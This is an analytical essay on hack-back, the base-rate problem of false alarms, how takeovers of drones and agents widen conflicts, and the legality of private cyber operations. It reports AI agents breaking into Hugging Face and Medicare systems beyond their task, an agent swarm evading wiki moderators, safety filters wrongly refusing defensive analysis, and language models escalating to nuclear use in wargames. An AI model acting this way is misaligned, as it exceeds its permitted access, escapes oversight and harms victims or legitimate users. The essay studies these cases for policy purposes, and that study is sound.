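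Defenders can look like attackers. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face could switch to GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the mistake only delayed its analysis. If a company mistakes a harmless visitor for an attacker and strikes back, the harm to the visitor may be much greater.

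### How many alarms are false

Such mistakes are common even with a good detector, because hostile visitors are rare. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 sessions, each a single visitor's connection to its systems, and 100 of them are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are invented for illustration. The share of flagged sessions that are hostile is:

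(100 × 0.99) / (100 × 0.99 + 999,900 × 0.001) ≈ 99 / 1,099 ≈ 9%

The detector wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand, but harmless sessions are so common that it flags ten of them for every attacker.

The company can improve on this by waiting to see whether a flagged visitor exploits a decoy, as Mantis does. Suppose the visitor does so in 90% of the hostile flagged sessions and 1% of the harmless ones.

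| Stage | Hostile sessions | Harmless sessions | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Flagged, then exploited a decoy | 89 | 10 | 90% |

The decoy helps so much because an attacker is 90 times as likely as a harmless visitor to exploit it. When a session does so, the odds shift from about 10 to 1 against it being hostile to about 9 to 1 in favour. However, 11 of the 100 attackers escape, because the detector misses one and about ten leave the decoy alone.

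The result depends heavily on how harmless visitors behave. A person who opens the wrong folder will rarely exploit a flaw in it, but an AI assistant that looks for shortcuts, as the one at the gym did, might often do so. If 10% of the harmless flagged sessions exploited the decoy, the share of hostile sessions would fall from 90% to 47%. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for the assistants people use, and it will probably rise as more of them browse for their users.

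Whether 9% or 90% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. At 9%, temporarily cutting off a visitor is worthwhile if cutting off a harmless one does less than about a tenth of the damage an attacker would do. That will often be true, because a harmless visitor can call the help desk. It is much less likely to be true of wiping a stranger's computer.

The 90% figure is only the chance that the session is hostile, and the computer behind a hostile session may not belong to the attacker. The Hugging Face intruder would have been one of the 89 hostile sessions in the table, but its address led to a Modal customer. If half of those 89 sessions came through hijacked computers, a company that struck back at the source of all 99 flagged sessions would hit about 45 hijacking victims and 10 harmless visitors. More than half of its strikes would hit innocent people, even though nine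 out of ten of its alarms were right.

To fix this, the company would need evidence that even a better detector couldn't provide, such as the hosting provider's customer records or the operator's logs, and it usually has neither.

### Schneier's case against hack-back

The US government's 2026 cyber strategy promises incentives for private companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". Schneier (2026), in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, takes this as a call for hack-back and considers it "an incredibly dumb idea". He argues that the victim can easily be wrong about who is attacking, since someone else may control the computer that looks like the source. He also argues that a peacetime counterattack is revenge and punishes people who have had no chance to defend themselves or face their accuser.

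The argument about punishment is convincing against retaliation but weaker against interrupting an attack in progress. A shopkeeper may stop a thief at the door without waiting for a trial. The argument about error applies to both, and the Hugging Face case strongly supports it.

A supporter of hack-back could reply that the error rate could be lowered by requiring companies to gather better evidence and having a court or government agency check it before they act. The police takeovers of botnets give this reply some support, because no serious damage from them has come to light. State supervision could also improve the evidence, because police can often compel a hosting company to name its customer, which a private victim cannot do.

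If police had asked Modal about the sandbox in July, they would soon have learned that it belonged to an innocent customer, and nobody would have attacked it. But Modal could then have switched the sandbox off, making a counterstrike unnecessary. In many cases, the enquiries needed to justify hack-back will also identify someone who can stop the attack by other means. The reply is more persuasive when the hosting company refuses to help or operates from a country that protects it.

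The other difficulty is that a supervisor may have little time to decide. According to Willison, OpenAI's agents went from a foothold on one Hugging Face machine to control of several clusters in under 13 hours. A supervisor would have had to decide within that time, but nobody at Hugging Face or OpenAI knew who was operating the agents until a week after the attack ended. Supervision can also fail when the supervisor hears only one side, as happened when a judge gave Microsoft control of No-IP's domains.

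Better evidence and supervision would therefore prevent many mistakes, but mostly in planned operations such as botnet takeovers. They would help much less when a company wants to strike back during an attack.

### What identifiers and logs could add

Earlier in 2026, a swarm of AI agents took over pages on a German wiki and used them as a message board. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others, according to Fortune (2026). Outside researchers later linked the agents to OpenAI, partly because the activity stopped abruptly after the site received visits that the researchers traced to OpenAI.

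This was reasonable evidence but not proof. OpenAI employees might have visited because they were investigating somebody else's agents, and the timing might have been a coincidence. The researchers turned out to be right, as OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that the agents were its own, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'* (2026).

The moderators could have avoided months of uncertainty if the agents' requests had carried an identifier with their operator's name and contact details. In the United States, most drones that require registration must already broadcast an identification number and the position of their control station or take-off point. An unsigned identifier on an AI agent's requests would be as easy to copy as the forged record in Olympic Destroyer, so the operator would have to sign it with a secret key. Even a valid signature would not show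 who was giving the agent its orders, because a hijacked agent may keep signing.

A signed identifier might have helped in the Medicare case. If Services Australia had noticed the intrusion, it could have asked OpenAI in June to stop the agent. The identifier would have been less useful to Hugging Face, because the commands came through another company's sandbox and the agent had no reason to pass its identifier along. Nor would identifiers help against criminals, who would leave them out.

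Identifiers are therefore more useful for clearing harmless agents than for catching hostile ones. If they let the company in the example above clear half of its 1,000 false alarms, the share of flagged sessions that are hostile would rise from 9% to about 17% before the company used any decoys. However, websites could also use identifiers to track or block honest users' assistants.

After an incident, the victim's logs can help investigators establish what an agent did, and the operator's logs may also show what task it had and who set it. After the Hugging Face incident, two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study the risks of advanced AI, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR and Redwood Research say they wanted to understand independently how the models had behaved. Investigators without access to OpenAI would have had to infer this from the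 damage.

They would have had some material to work with, because the security company HiddenLayer found working files that the agent had left in two public repositories during the attack. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes a catalogue of 547 items, of which the company retrieved 510, including the source code of dozens of tool families. Investigators can use such files to link attacks, but anyone could have copied them, and an attacker who reused the tools could make a new intrusion look like OpenAI's work.

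Logs are of little use if nobody acts on them. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised there was no need to stop it. Researchers have since found that OpenAI's agents were hijacking Hugging Face user accounts and probing the site as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

Operators could also compare records with victims sooner. OpenAI asked about its own data when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. If the two companies had exchanged lists of suspicious server names and accounts that day, they might have found the connection three days earlier. An operator that discovers a break-in by its own agent should notify the victim through a contact monitored around the clock. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread for almost 36 hours.

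## How a takeover can widen a conflict

A defender who diverts a hostile machine may send it into a country or company uninvolved in the attack. This happened repeatedly in 2026, when Russia interfered with the satellite navigation of Ukrainian drones aimed at Russian ports. Some crashed in Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland, all members of NATO, and one crash helped to bring down Latvia's government. Russia has threatened the Baltic states, but by early December no government had retaliated with force. A company facing an AI attacker may not have the time to think that those governments had.

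### The drones that came down in NATO countries

Ukraine was attacking ports that handle nearly 40% of Russia's oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). The flight path from Ukraine runs along Latvia's eastern border, so a drone that drifts west soon enters NATO airspace. The early entries in this table are based on Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) and *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw research institute.

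| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Varėna district, Lithuania | A drone that radar had missed crashed near a lake |
| 25 March | Auvere, Estonia | A drone hit a power plant's chimney but did not interrupt the supply |
| 25 March | Krāslava municipality, Latvia | A drone crashed in a village |
| 29 March | South-eastern Finland | Two drones crashed, and Ukraine apologised |
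| 7 May | Rēzekne, Latvia | A drone hit an empty oil tank |
| 19 May | Southern Estonia | A Romanian jet shot down a drone |
| 20 May | Vilnius, Lithuania | Residents and members of parliament took shelter, and the airport closed |
| 8 June | Eastern Latvia | A French jet shot down a drone |
| 14 August | Balvi municipality, Latvia | An Italian jet shot down a drone |
| 11 November | Lithuania | NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone and failed |

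The crash at Rēzekne did the most political damage. Nobody was hurt in the fire it caused, but the drone had flown nearly 50 kilometres into Latvia without anyone stopping it. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa forced out her defence minister, Andris Sprūds, because Latvia had been too slow to set up its anti-drone defences. *Latvia's PM resigns in fallout over stray Ukrainian drones* (Hallam, 2026) reported that his party called him a scapegoat and left the coalition. Siliņa resigned on 14 May. OSW's *Latvia* (2026) describes the crash as "merely" a catalyst, because the coalition had been quarrelling since the previous autumn. Parliament approved a new government later in May.

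The Romanian jet that fired on 19 May was already in the air on a training flight. The drone had crossed from Russia around noon, and the jet destroyed it at 12:14, according to DW. NATO told Reuters that its Baltic patrols had not fired a missile in the alliance's defence since they began in 2004.

On 8 June, the French crew identified their target before firing and brought it down over an uninhabited area (The War Zone, *Video Captures Rafale Fighter’s Drone Kill Over Baltic*, 2026). Latvia's National Armed Forces blamed Russian electronic warfare for another incursion in August (*Foreign drone shot down by allied fighter jets in Latvian airspace*, 2026), although Connor noted that the drone's origin was still unclear (*NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia*, 2026).

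The drone of 11 November flew from Belarus into Lithuania, briefly entered Poland, turned back and later crossed into Latvia. NATO pilots found it near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, and held their fire because it was over a built-up area. They attacked it later, and fragments of a missile that missed fell in northern Lithuania, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). Observers also reported dozens of suspected weather balloons moving from Belarus that night, so the defenders had to distinguish the drone from many harmless objects.

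By December Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace on 12 days. Six of the drones fell on Estonian territory, but Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) gives places for only five. The sixth may be a drone found in long grass on 10 June. It carried a warhead of about 5 kilograms and had probably been lying there for a week, according to European Pravda's *Armed drone found in Estonia was likely stray Ukrainian UAV* (2026).

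### Steered or strayed

Ukraine says Russia sends the drones into NATO countries on purpose. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Ukrainian investigations had "proved" this, and a ministry spokesman told Reuters that Ukraine had supporting intelligence. Ukraine does not appear to have published the investigations or the intelligence. Lithuania's foreign minister also called the diversion deliberate.

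Russia has the equipment to mislead drones over a wide area. C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters in May in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic coast, up from three at the start of 2025. The transmitters reach up to 450 kilometres. Researchers from Poland and the United States traced interference to two sites in Kaliningrad, both beside known electronic warfare units.

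This is good evidence of Russia's capability but weak evidence of its intentions, because Russia would want more transmitters to protect its ports whether or not it also wanted drones to land in Latvia. Rēzekne is about 470 kilometres from the city of Kaliningrad, and a low-flying drone that far away would be well below the transmitters' horizon. Some other source of interference probably misled the drone that crashed there.

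Russia also had a motive for diverting the drones. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace* (2026), which presents Ukraine's side, quotes an Atlantic Council researcher who argues that Russia wants Baltic citizens to wonder whether helping Ukraine is bringing the war to them. Re:Baltica's *How Russian propaganda created the tale of Baltic’s opening the skies* describes how Russian propaganda quickly exploited the March crashes by spreading a claim that the three Baltic countries had opened their airspace to Ukraine. This doesn't show that Russia planned the diversion, because it could have exploited an accident just as easily.

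The numbers fit an accident better than a deliberate act. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against targets near Estonia during the same period. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than 2% entered Estonia, and most left within minutes. Ukraine's defensive spoofing appears to have sent about 6% of Russia's Shahed-type drones into Belarus in November 2024. Interference meant only to protect a target can therefore produce at least as many strays as Estonia has seen.

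*Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, an analysis from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, describes claims of systematic takeover as "likely exaggerated" and navigation errors as more plausible in most cases. Estonia's military intelligence chief took a similar view after a Ukrainian drone crashed there in August 2025. According to Espreso, he said Russia's jamming was meant to protect its strategic sites and was not directed at Estonia or NATO.

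Ukraine's choice of route may contribute too. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this. Herem saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's assurance that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonia, but he listed human and technical mistakes in setting routes among the possible causes.

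Russia's defences probably sent most of the drones off course by accident, though Russia may have steered some of them deliberately. Investigators could tell from a recovered drone's navigation records that it had computed a false position, but not why someone had sent the false signal. Even if the drones strayed by accident, Russia bears some responsibility, because it continued its interference after the crashes in March, when it knew where that interference could send armed drones.

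### From a stray machine to a wider conflict

A takeover can widen a conflict most directly by harming a third party. No stray Ukrainian drone is known to have killed anyone, but if one hit a block of flats, the victims' government would have to decide whether to blame the country that launched it or the country that misdirected it. Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president, has already suggested that the Baltic states should invoke NATO's mutual defence clause against Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) describes his suggestion as part of a wider effort to divide Ukraine from its supporters.

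**A defensive act can look like an attack.** Russia can describe its interference as protection for its ports, while Lithuania sees weapons arriving over its capital. The NATO missile that missed in November fell inside Lithuania, but one fired near the Russian border could land in Russia and look like an attack. The Estonian politician Mart Helme worried that Russia would start shooting down drones over Estonia, sending its missiles into Estonian airspace. Similarly, a company that enters a foreign server to collect evidence may look like an intruder to the server's owner.

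Whoever takes over a hostile machine can use it as a weapon. If Russia had full control of a Ukrainian drone, it could fly it into a Baltic town, and the wreckage would make Ukraine look responsible. There is no public evidence that Russia has done this. A defender who takes over an attacking AI agent gains a program that is already good at breaking into computers. The defender may be tempted to send it back into a network that looks like the attacker's but belongs to another victim.

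A diverted machine may also find a target by itself. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, said that some long-range drones search for targets resembling those they are programmed to attack. He thought the oil tanks at Rēzekne might have resembled ones in Russia, though Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* says there is no direct confirmation of this. If he is right, whoever misdirected the drone led it to a different set of possible targets without choosing any of them.

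**Retaliation can hit the wrong party.** Russia accuses the Baltic states of letting Ukraine attack through their airspace. They deny it, and Meduza found no independent confirmation. In May, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukrainian troops were already at Latvian bases and threatened "just retribution", according to Daily Herald's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*. The service added that the locations of Latvia's "decision-making centers" were well known.

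The threats continued through the autumn. On 23 November Russia summoned Estonia's senior diplomat in Moscow and warned that letting drones through could lead to open war, according to Daily Baltic's *Kuusk says Russia is playing victim with threats against Estonia* (2026). A week later a deputy foreign minister promised that Russia would respond with "military-technical" measures and in its military planning, as Kommersant's *МИД РФ пообещал учесть «враждебные действия» Эстонии в военном планировании* (2026) reports. If Russia acted on these threats, it would punish Estonia for drones that Russia's own interference may have sent there.

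So far, the threats seem to be aimed mostly at audiences in Russia. A Baltic security official told Reuters that Moscow wanted to hide its difficulty in stopping Ukrainian drones, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung sees little sign that Moscow wants a war with NATO. The Baltic governments also helped limit the conflict by continuing to support Ukraine even when its drones fell on their territory. Other governments might have reacted differently, particularly if people had died.

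### The pressure to automate

Fourteen minutes was enough time for the Romanian pilot over Estonia. In Tracebit's tests of AI agents attacking a cloud account, agents also took an average of 14 minutes to reach a critical action. The first alarm came after about six minutes on average, which left the defender about eight minutes to respond.

An analyst with eight minutes to respond might need four to wake up and log in and three to read the alert, which would leave one to decide and act. Because the figures are averages, some attacks would be over before the analyst had finished reading.

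The test account was deliberately vulnerable, so attacks on a well-run company should usually take longer. The intruder at Hugging Face needed most of a day to get from its first machine to several computer clusters. But the company learned of the attack too late to use that time, and attacks are getting faster. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest quarter of intruders stole data four times as fast in 2025 as in 2024, according to a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026).

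Attackers can also run many intrusions at once. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect future agents to pursue thousands of targets in parallel, and warn that defences that depend on human analysis may soon stop working.

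A company therefore has good reason to let software cancel a stolen password or isolate an infected computer without waiting for a person. Tracebit's decoys with trigger text already work this way. The need for speed does not justify an automatic strike on somebody else's computer, because shutting the intruder out of the company's own systems already removes most of the urgency.

### Machines answering machines

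Suppose an attacker enters company A through a hijacked server at company B. If A's defence program cancels the stolen password, the attacker looks for another one, A's program cancels that too, and the conflict stays inside A. This can still harm A. For example, an attacker who understands the program might cause it to lock out A's own staff.

If A's program attacks the server at B instead, B's defence program detects a real attack from A and responds. The two companies are now attacking each other while the original attacker does nothing. More companies will join if their computers are hit and their programs respond automatically.

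Whether such a chain spreads depends on two numbers. Let k be the number of other companies that each program strikes, and q the share of them whose own programs strike back at others. Each company in the fight then draws in R more on average, where:

R = k × q

If k is 3 and q is 0.5, R is 1.5. After ten further rounds, the expected number of companies that have struck someone is:

1 + R + R² + … + R¹⁰ ≈ 171

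At 30 seconds a round, this would take five minutes, less than the warning time in Tracebit's tests. If only one company in five strikes back, R falls to 0.6 and the chain ends after an average of 2.5 companies. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every strike reaches a new company, so it exaggerates the spread once companies start hitting each other again. Still, it shows why a rule that prevents most programs from striking back could limit the spread more than making each strike slightly more accurate.

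No such chain between companies seems to have become public. The closest real example may be the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs bought and sold futures contracts among themselves as prices collapsed. The US market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes how an automatic safeguard paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, after which its price stabilised and began to recover. A fight between company networks has no equivalent of a market exchange, which can stop everyone at once.

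A person can still set limits before the attack by deciding what the program may touch. During the attack, the program can contain the intruder, then wait for someone's approval before acting outside the company's network. Afterwards, staff can restore access that the program cut off by mistake. Asking someone to watch every exchange and press a stop button is a much weaker safeguard, because ten exchanges may be over before that person understands the first.

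The Baltic air patrols still leave room for judgement during an incident. Latvia's defence minister told reporters that NATO command made the final decision to fire in the June case (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). According to C4ISRNET, the decision belongs to national governments, which set their own rules for when pilots may shoot. The two accounts may refer to different stages, such as general permission and the order itself. In a faster exchange, uncertainty about who decides could use up most of the available time.

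### Language models in wargames

If a company or an army handed these decisions to a language model, the model might escalate more readily than a person would. Researchers have tested this in wargames, mostly with models playing national leaders.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but never chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw.

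GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This may be Payne's most relevant result for automated defence, where there is nearly always a deadline. But the deadline in these games was the end of the game, so the player faced no consequences afterwards, whereas real leaders would.

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play teams of American decision-makers in a fictional crisis with China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on much of the general approach but differed significantly on individual actions. The results also depended on which model was used and whether it decided directly or first simulated a discussion. In those discussions, the simulated advisers agreed with each other far too easily, and describing them as pacifists or as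 aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put eight copies of a model in charge of eight fictional countries. They tested five models in three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

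These studies are weak evidence of how often a model would escalate a real crisis. The researchers chose the available actions, and including nuclear weapons in a game encourages players to use them. The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction, and developers have since replaced all of them. A network defence program usually has a narrower task, such as deciding whether to block a computer. The comparison with experts is the most useful design because people also play violently in wargames. However, the experts risked nothing by making a bad decision.

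The studies are better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on details its owner might overlook. If a company tests a defence program without time pressure and then gives it eight minutes to respond, the program may behave in ways the company never tested.

### Why cyberattacks have seldom escalated

Real cyberattacks have caused much less escalation than one might expect from the wargames. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that caused the same damage by different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force when the damage came from a cyberattack. Kreps and Schneider call this difference a firebreak because it can keep a cyber conflict from becoming an armed one.

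Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan give more practical reasons why a government may not escalate in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A government that wants to hit back may have no suitable way into its opponent's systems at that moment. Even if it does, the effect is uncertain and often limited, and the attack may reveal a flaw that the government wanted to keep secret for later use. They add that governments will rarely answer with military force, because cyberattacks seldom do enough damage to justify it.

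AI weakens some of these reasons. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to shorten preparations that now take months. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could complete a 32-step simulated intrusion without human help, though only against small and weakly defended networks. If finding a way in takes less time and effort, a government will more often have a counterattack ready and will lose less by revealing it.

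The other reasons are more durable, because faster attacks don't necessarily do more damage and people would still decide whether to respond to one with missiles. Australia's government responded to the Medicare breach with public criticism, but this is only modest support for the finding because the agent belonged to a company in an allied country.

The firebreak that Kreps and Schneider describe depends on people's reluctance to escalate, which an automated defender lacks unless someone builds in a similar limit. An automated defender can also act many times before a leader knows there is a decision to make. The historical finding therefore probably still applies to wars between states, but it offers little reassurance to companies whose programs might damage each other within minutes. A conflict could become dangerous for states if this damage reached a hospital or a power grid, because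 leaders would be responding to deaths and might not know clearly who caused them.

### What could slow it down

Reversible actions limit the harm from a mistake. A company that suspends an account can restore it the next morning, so a program can reasonably do this without human approval. Deleting files or wiping a server is harder to undo, and releasing a worm like Welchia cannot be undone at all. Even reversible actions can do lasting harm if they interrupt something urgent, such as a hospital's access to patient records. Spoofing a drone is only partly reversible, because the drone may be over another country by the time the defender switches off the transmitter.

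The most valuable restraint seems to be requiring a person to approve any action that has effects outside one's own network. This would stop the chain between companies A and B at the first strike. It has little downside because the urgent work of shutting out the intruder happens inside the network and wouldn't need approval. The person approving the action needs evidence about who owns the target and enough authority to refuse.

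Waiting for a person to decide is more dangerous when the hostile machine can kill someone. In May, Romanian pilots had permission to fire at a Russian drone over the city of Galați, but could not do so without endangering civilians. The drone hit an apartment block and wounded two people. The pilots may have been right to hold their fire, since debris or a stray missile could have done more harm. On a computer network, the defender can usually cut off the intruder while waiting, an option the pilots did not have.

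Hotlines between Ukraine and the countries its drones strayed into worked fairly well. WTOP's *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* reports that Estonia's defence minister contacted his Ukrainian counterpart immediately after the shoot-down in May, and a Ukrainian official told The Kyiv Independent that the governments were in daily contact. But an Estonian opposition politician complained that Ukraine gave no notice when it launched drones in Estonia's direction, according to Veridica's *Did Ukraine intentionally violate NATO airspace* (2026).

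Relations between Russia and the Baltic states are more dangerous, and their contact has mostly consisted of formal protests. A hotline can carry a simple warning that a drone has gone astray and is not part of an attack, though it cannot create trust. AI companies and the operators of important networks need a similar hotline to a contact who can stop an agent, as the delays over the Medicare breach showed.

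Shared incident reports could show a company that the computer attacking it belongs to another victim. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard format for alerts about AI agents and an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would combine them. An attack spread across several models and services might leave each company with only a few weak clues, which the exchange could connect.

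Both are still proposals, and any exchange would have to be very fast to help during an eight-minute attack. An exchange could also spread mistakes. If hundreds of defence programs automatically blocked every address on a shared list, one false report could cut an innocent company off from all of them. Each alert should therefore include a confidence level and expire unless someone confirms it.

Published reports also help after an incident. Estonia published a count of 39 incursions, with dates and places. Outsiders can compare that number with the thousands of drones flown nearby, and the count makes Russia's claim of a secret air corridor harder to believe, though Russia still repeated it.

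Making machines harder to divert would prevent some of these incidents. Ukraine is fitting newer long-range drones with antennas that filter out false signals and with visual and inertial navigation. Fewer armed drones would then end up over Latvia, but more would reach Russia's ports, and Russia might escalate for that reason instead.

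## Who may lawfully take control

In most countries, only the state may take over someone else's drone or computer, and a company may defend itself only within its own network. The United States has begun to relax this rule by planning to hire companies to hack foreign criminals, while Japan has given similar work to its police and armed forces. Under either system, misidentifying a machine's owner can make an otherwise lawful operation unlawful.

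### No right to hit back

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. It forbids intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It also forbids sending a program or command in order to damage a computer without authorisation. The law has no exception for self-defence, so a company that breaks into the server attacking it can commit the same offence as the attacker.

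In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law by ruling that people do not break it merely by misusing an account they are entitled to use. Raghavan and colleagues doubt that this helps defenders, who have no permission to be on the attacker's machine at all. Other countries have similar laws. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States and most European countries have joined, requires its members to make unauthorised access a crime.

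A company has much more freedom on its own computers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets it monitor them and use defensive measures on them, but does not cover measures that break into or seriously harm other people's systems. Raghavan and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who try to trick a finance chief into sending them money. The company can set up a plausible website, invite the fraudsters to enter their bank details, and record the traffic. If the website also installed a program on the fraudsters' computers to log their keystrokes, the company could violate the CFAA and the laws against wiretapping.

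The 2015 law is temporary. In September, Cooper and Chertoff, lawyers at Jenner & Block, expected Congress to extend it only to 11 December 2026. If the law lapsed, decoys would probably stay lawful, since the CFAA does not forbid keeping false files on one's own machines, but companies would lose an explicit permission.

A company that wants to act beyond its own systems can go to court, as Microsoft did in 2020 to disable the TrickBot botnet's command servers. Going to court is slower than hacking back, but a judge sees the plan before the company acts.

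### The August memorandum

On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a programme in which private companies hack foreign criminal groups for the government. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows surveillance operations, in which a company secretly enters a computer to collect information, and effects operations, in which it manipulates, disrupts or destroys a system. Taking control of a system would count as an effects operation.

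**Companies under federal control.** Only vetted American companies can take part. Each must sign a contract with one of the two departments, which will review its participation at least once a year. Companies may act only on the government's behalf. The memorandum therefore does not permit independent hack-back, as the law firm Wiley stresses in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026).

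Federal control matters because the CFAA exempts the lawfully authorised work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) write in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that no court has squarely decided whether this exemption covers a private company working for such an agency. Crowell's *License to Hack*, from another law firm, expresses more confidence that a federal contract makes the work legal. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said on a panel that the memorandum creates no new authorities and cannot override the CFAA. He is right, because a president cannot amend a statute by memorandum. The programme's legality therefore depends on how courts interpret the exemption, which they have hardly examined.

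The programme may target only foreign criminal groups. A group qualifies if it commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests and is neither part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under a foreign government's direction. A gang that takes some orders from a government but otherwise works for itself can therefore still be a target. A group will be presumed independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

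The programme's two executive directors, one from each department, must consult each other and approve each operation in writing before a company acts. But companies can propose targets, using information they obtain under commercial agreements with other businesses. A company could therefore earn money from an operation it had suggested.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum leaves open whether somebody more senior could approve one. Because the limit on death and injury covers only likely harm, an operation with a one-in-twenty chance of disabling a hospital would arguably pass. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (2026) points out that the memorandum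 sets no comparable limit on lesser harm, such as an outage at a cloud provider.

The departments may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. This is a small sum compared with the damage an operation could do. Divided among the 1.8 million customers whom No-IP said Microsoft had cut off in 2014, $1 million would come to about 56 cents each. The memorandum also does not direct forfeited money to the people harmed.

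A company that finds it has gone beyond an approved operation must stop, limit what it keeps of any data it collected, and notify the programme's coordination centre. The centre informs the Justice Department, but nobody has to tell the victim. The memorandum's examples all involve a US person, a computer in the United States, or a computer that a US person controls. If a company hit a Dutch firm's computer by mistake, these duties would apply only if the approval had not included that computer.

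Jason Kikta, a security specialist on the same panel as Bailey, complained that these safeguards deal only with accidental targeting of Americans, not deliberate targeting. The memorandum does require any necessary legal authorisation, from a judge or otherwise, before an operation aimed at an American, but it does not settle when a judge's approval is necessary.

### Progress and criticism since August

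The programme's operating procedures were due on 11 October. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that four days later the administration was still recruiting the programme's leaders and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies. Neither the procedures nor any operation seems to have become public. The directors must send the White House a first status report by 8 February 2027.

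The government's public position has changed quickly. In May, Raghavan and colleagues cited National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that the administration was not asking companies to conduct offensive operations. By September, Cairncross was arguing that letting businesses help deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

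Hardy (2026) notes in *Missed the Marque* that the press soon called the companies "privateers", but privateers lived on what they captured, and the memorandum gives companies no share of anything they recover. Cooper and Chertoff add that federal agencies generally may not accept free services, so the contracts will probably have to pay the companies.

The most serious criticism is that criminals are difficult to distinguish from governments, especially in Russia, as DiMolfetta (2026) explains in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) adds that North Korean state hackers steal money and that some Chinese ones commit crimes on the side. Distinguishing criminals from state hackers could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have gone. The presumption of independence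 avoids this delay by letting an operation go ahead when the evidence is unclear, but that is also when the company is most likely to hit a foreign government by mistake. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings about escalation and attribution the day after the memorandum appeared.

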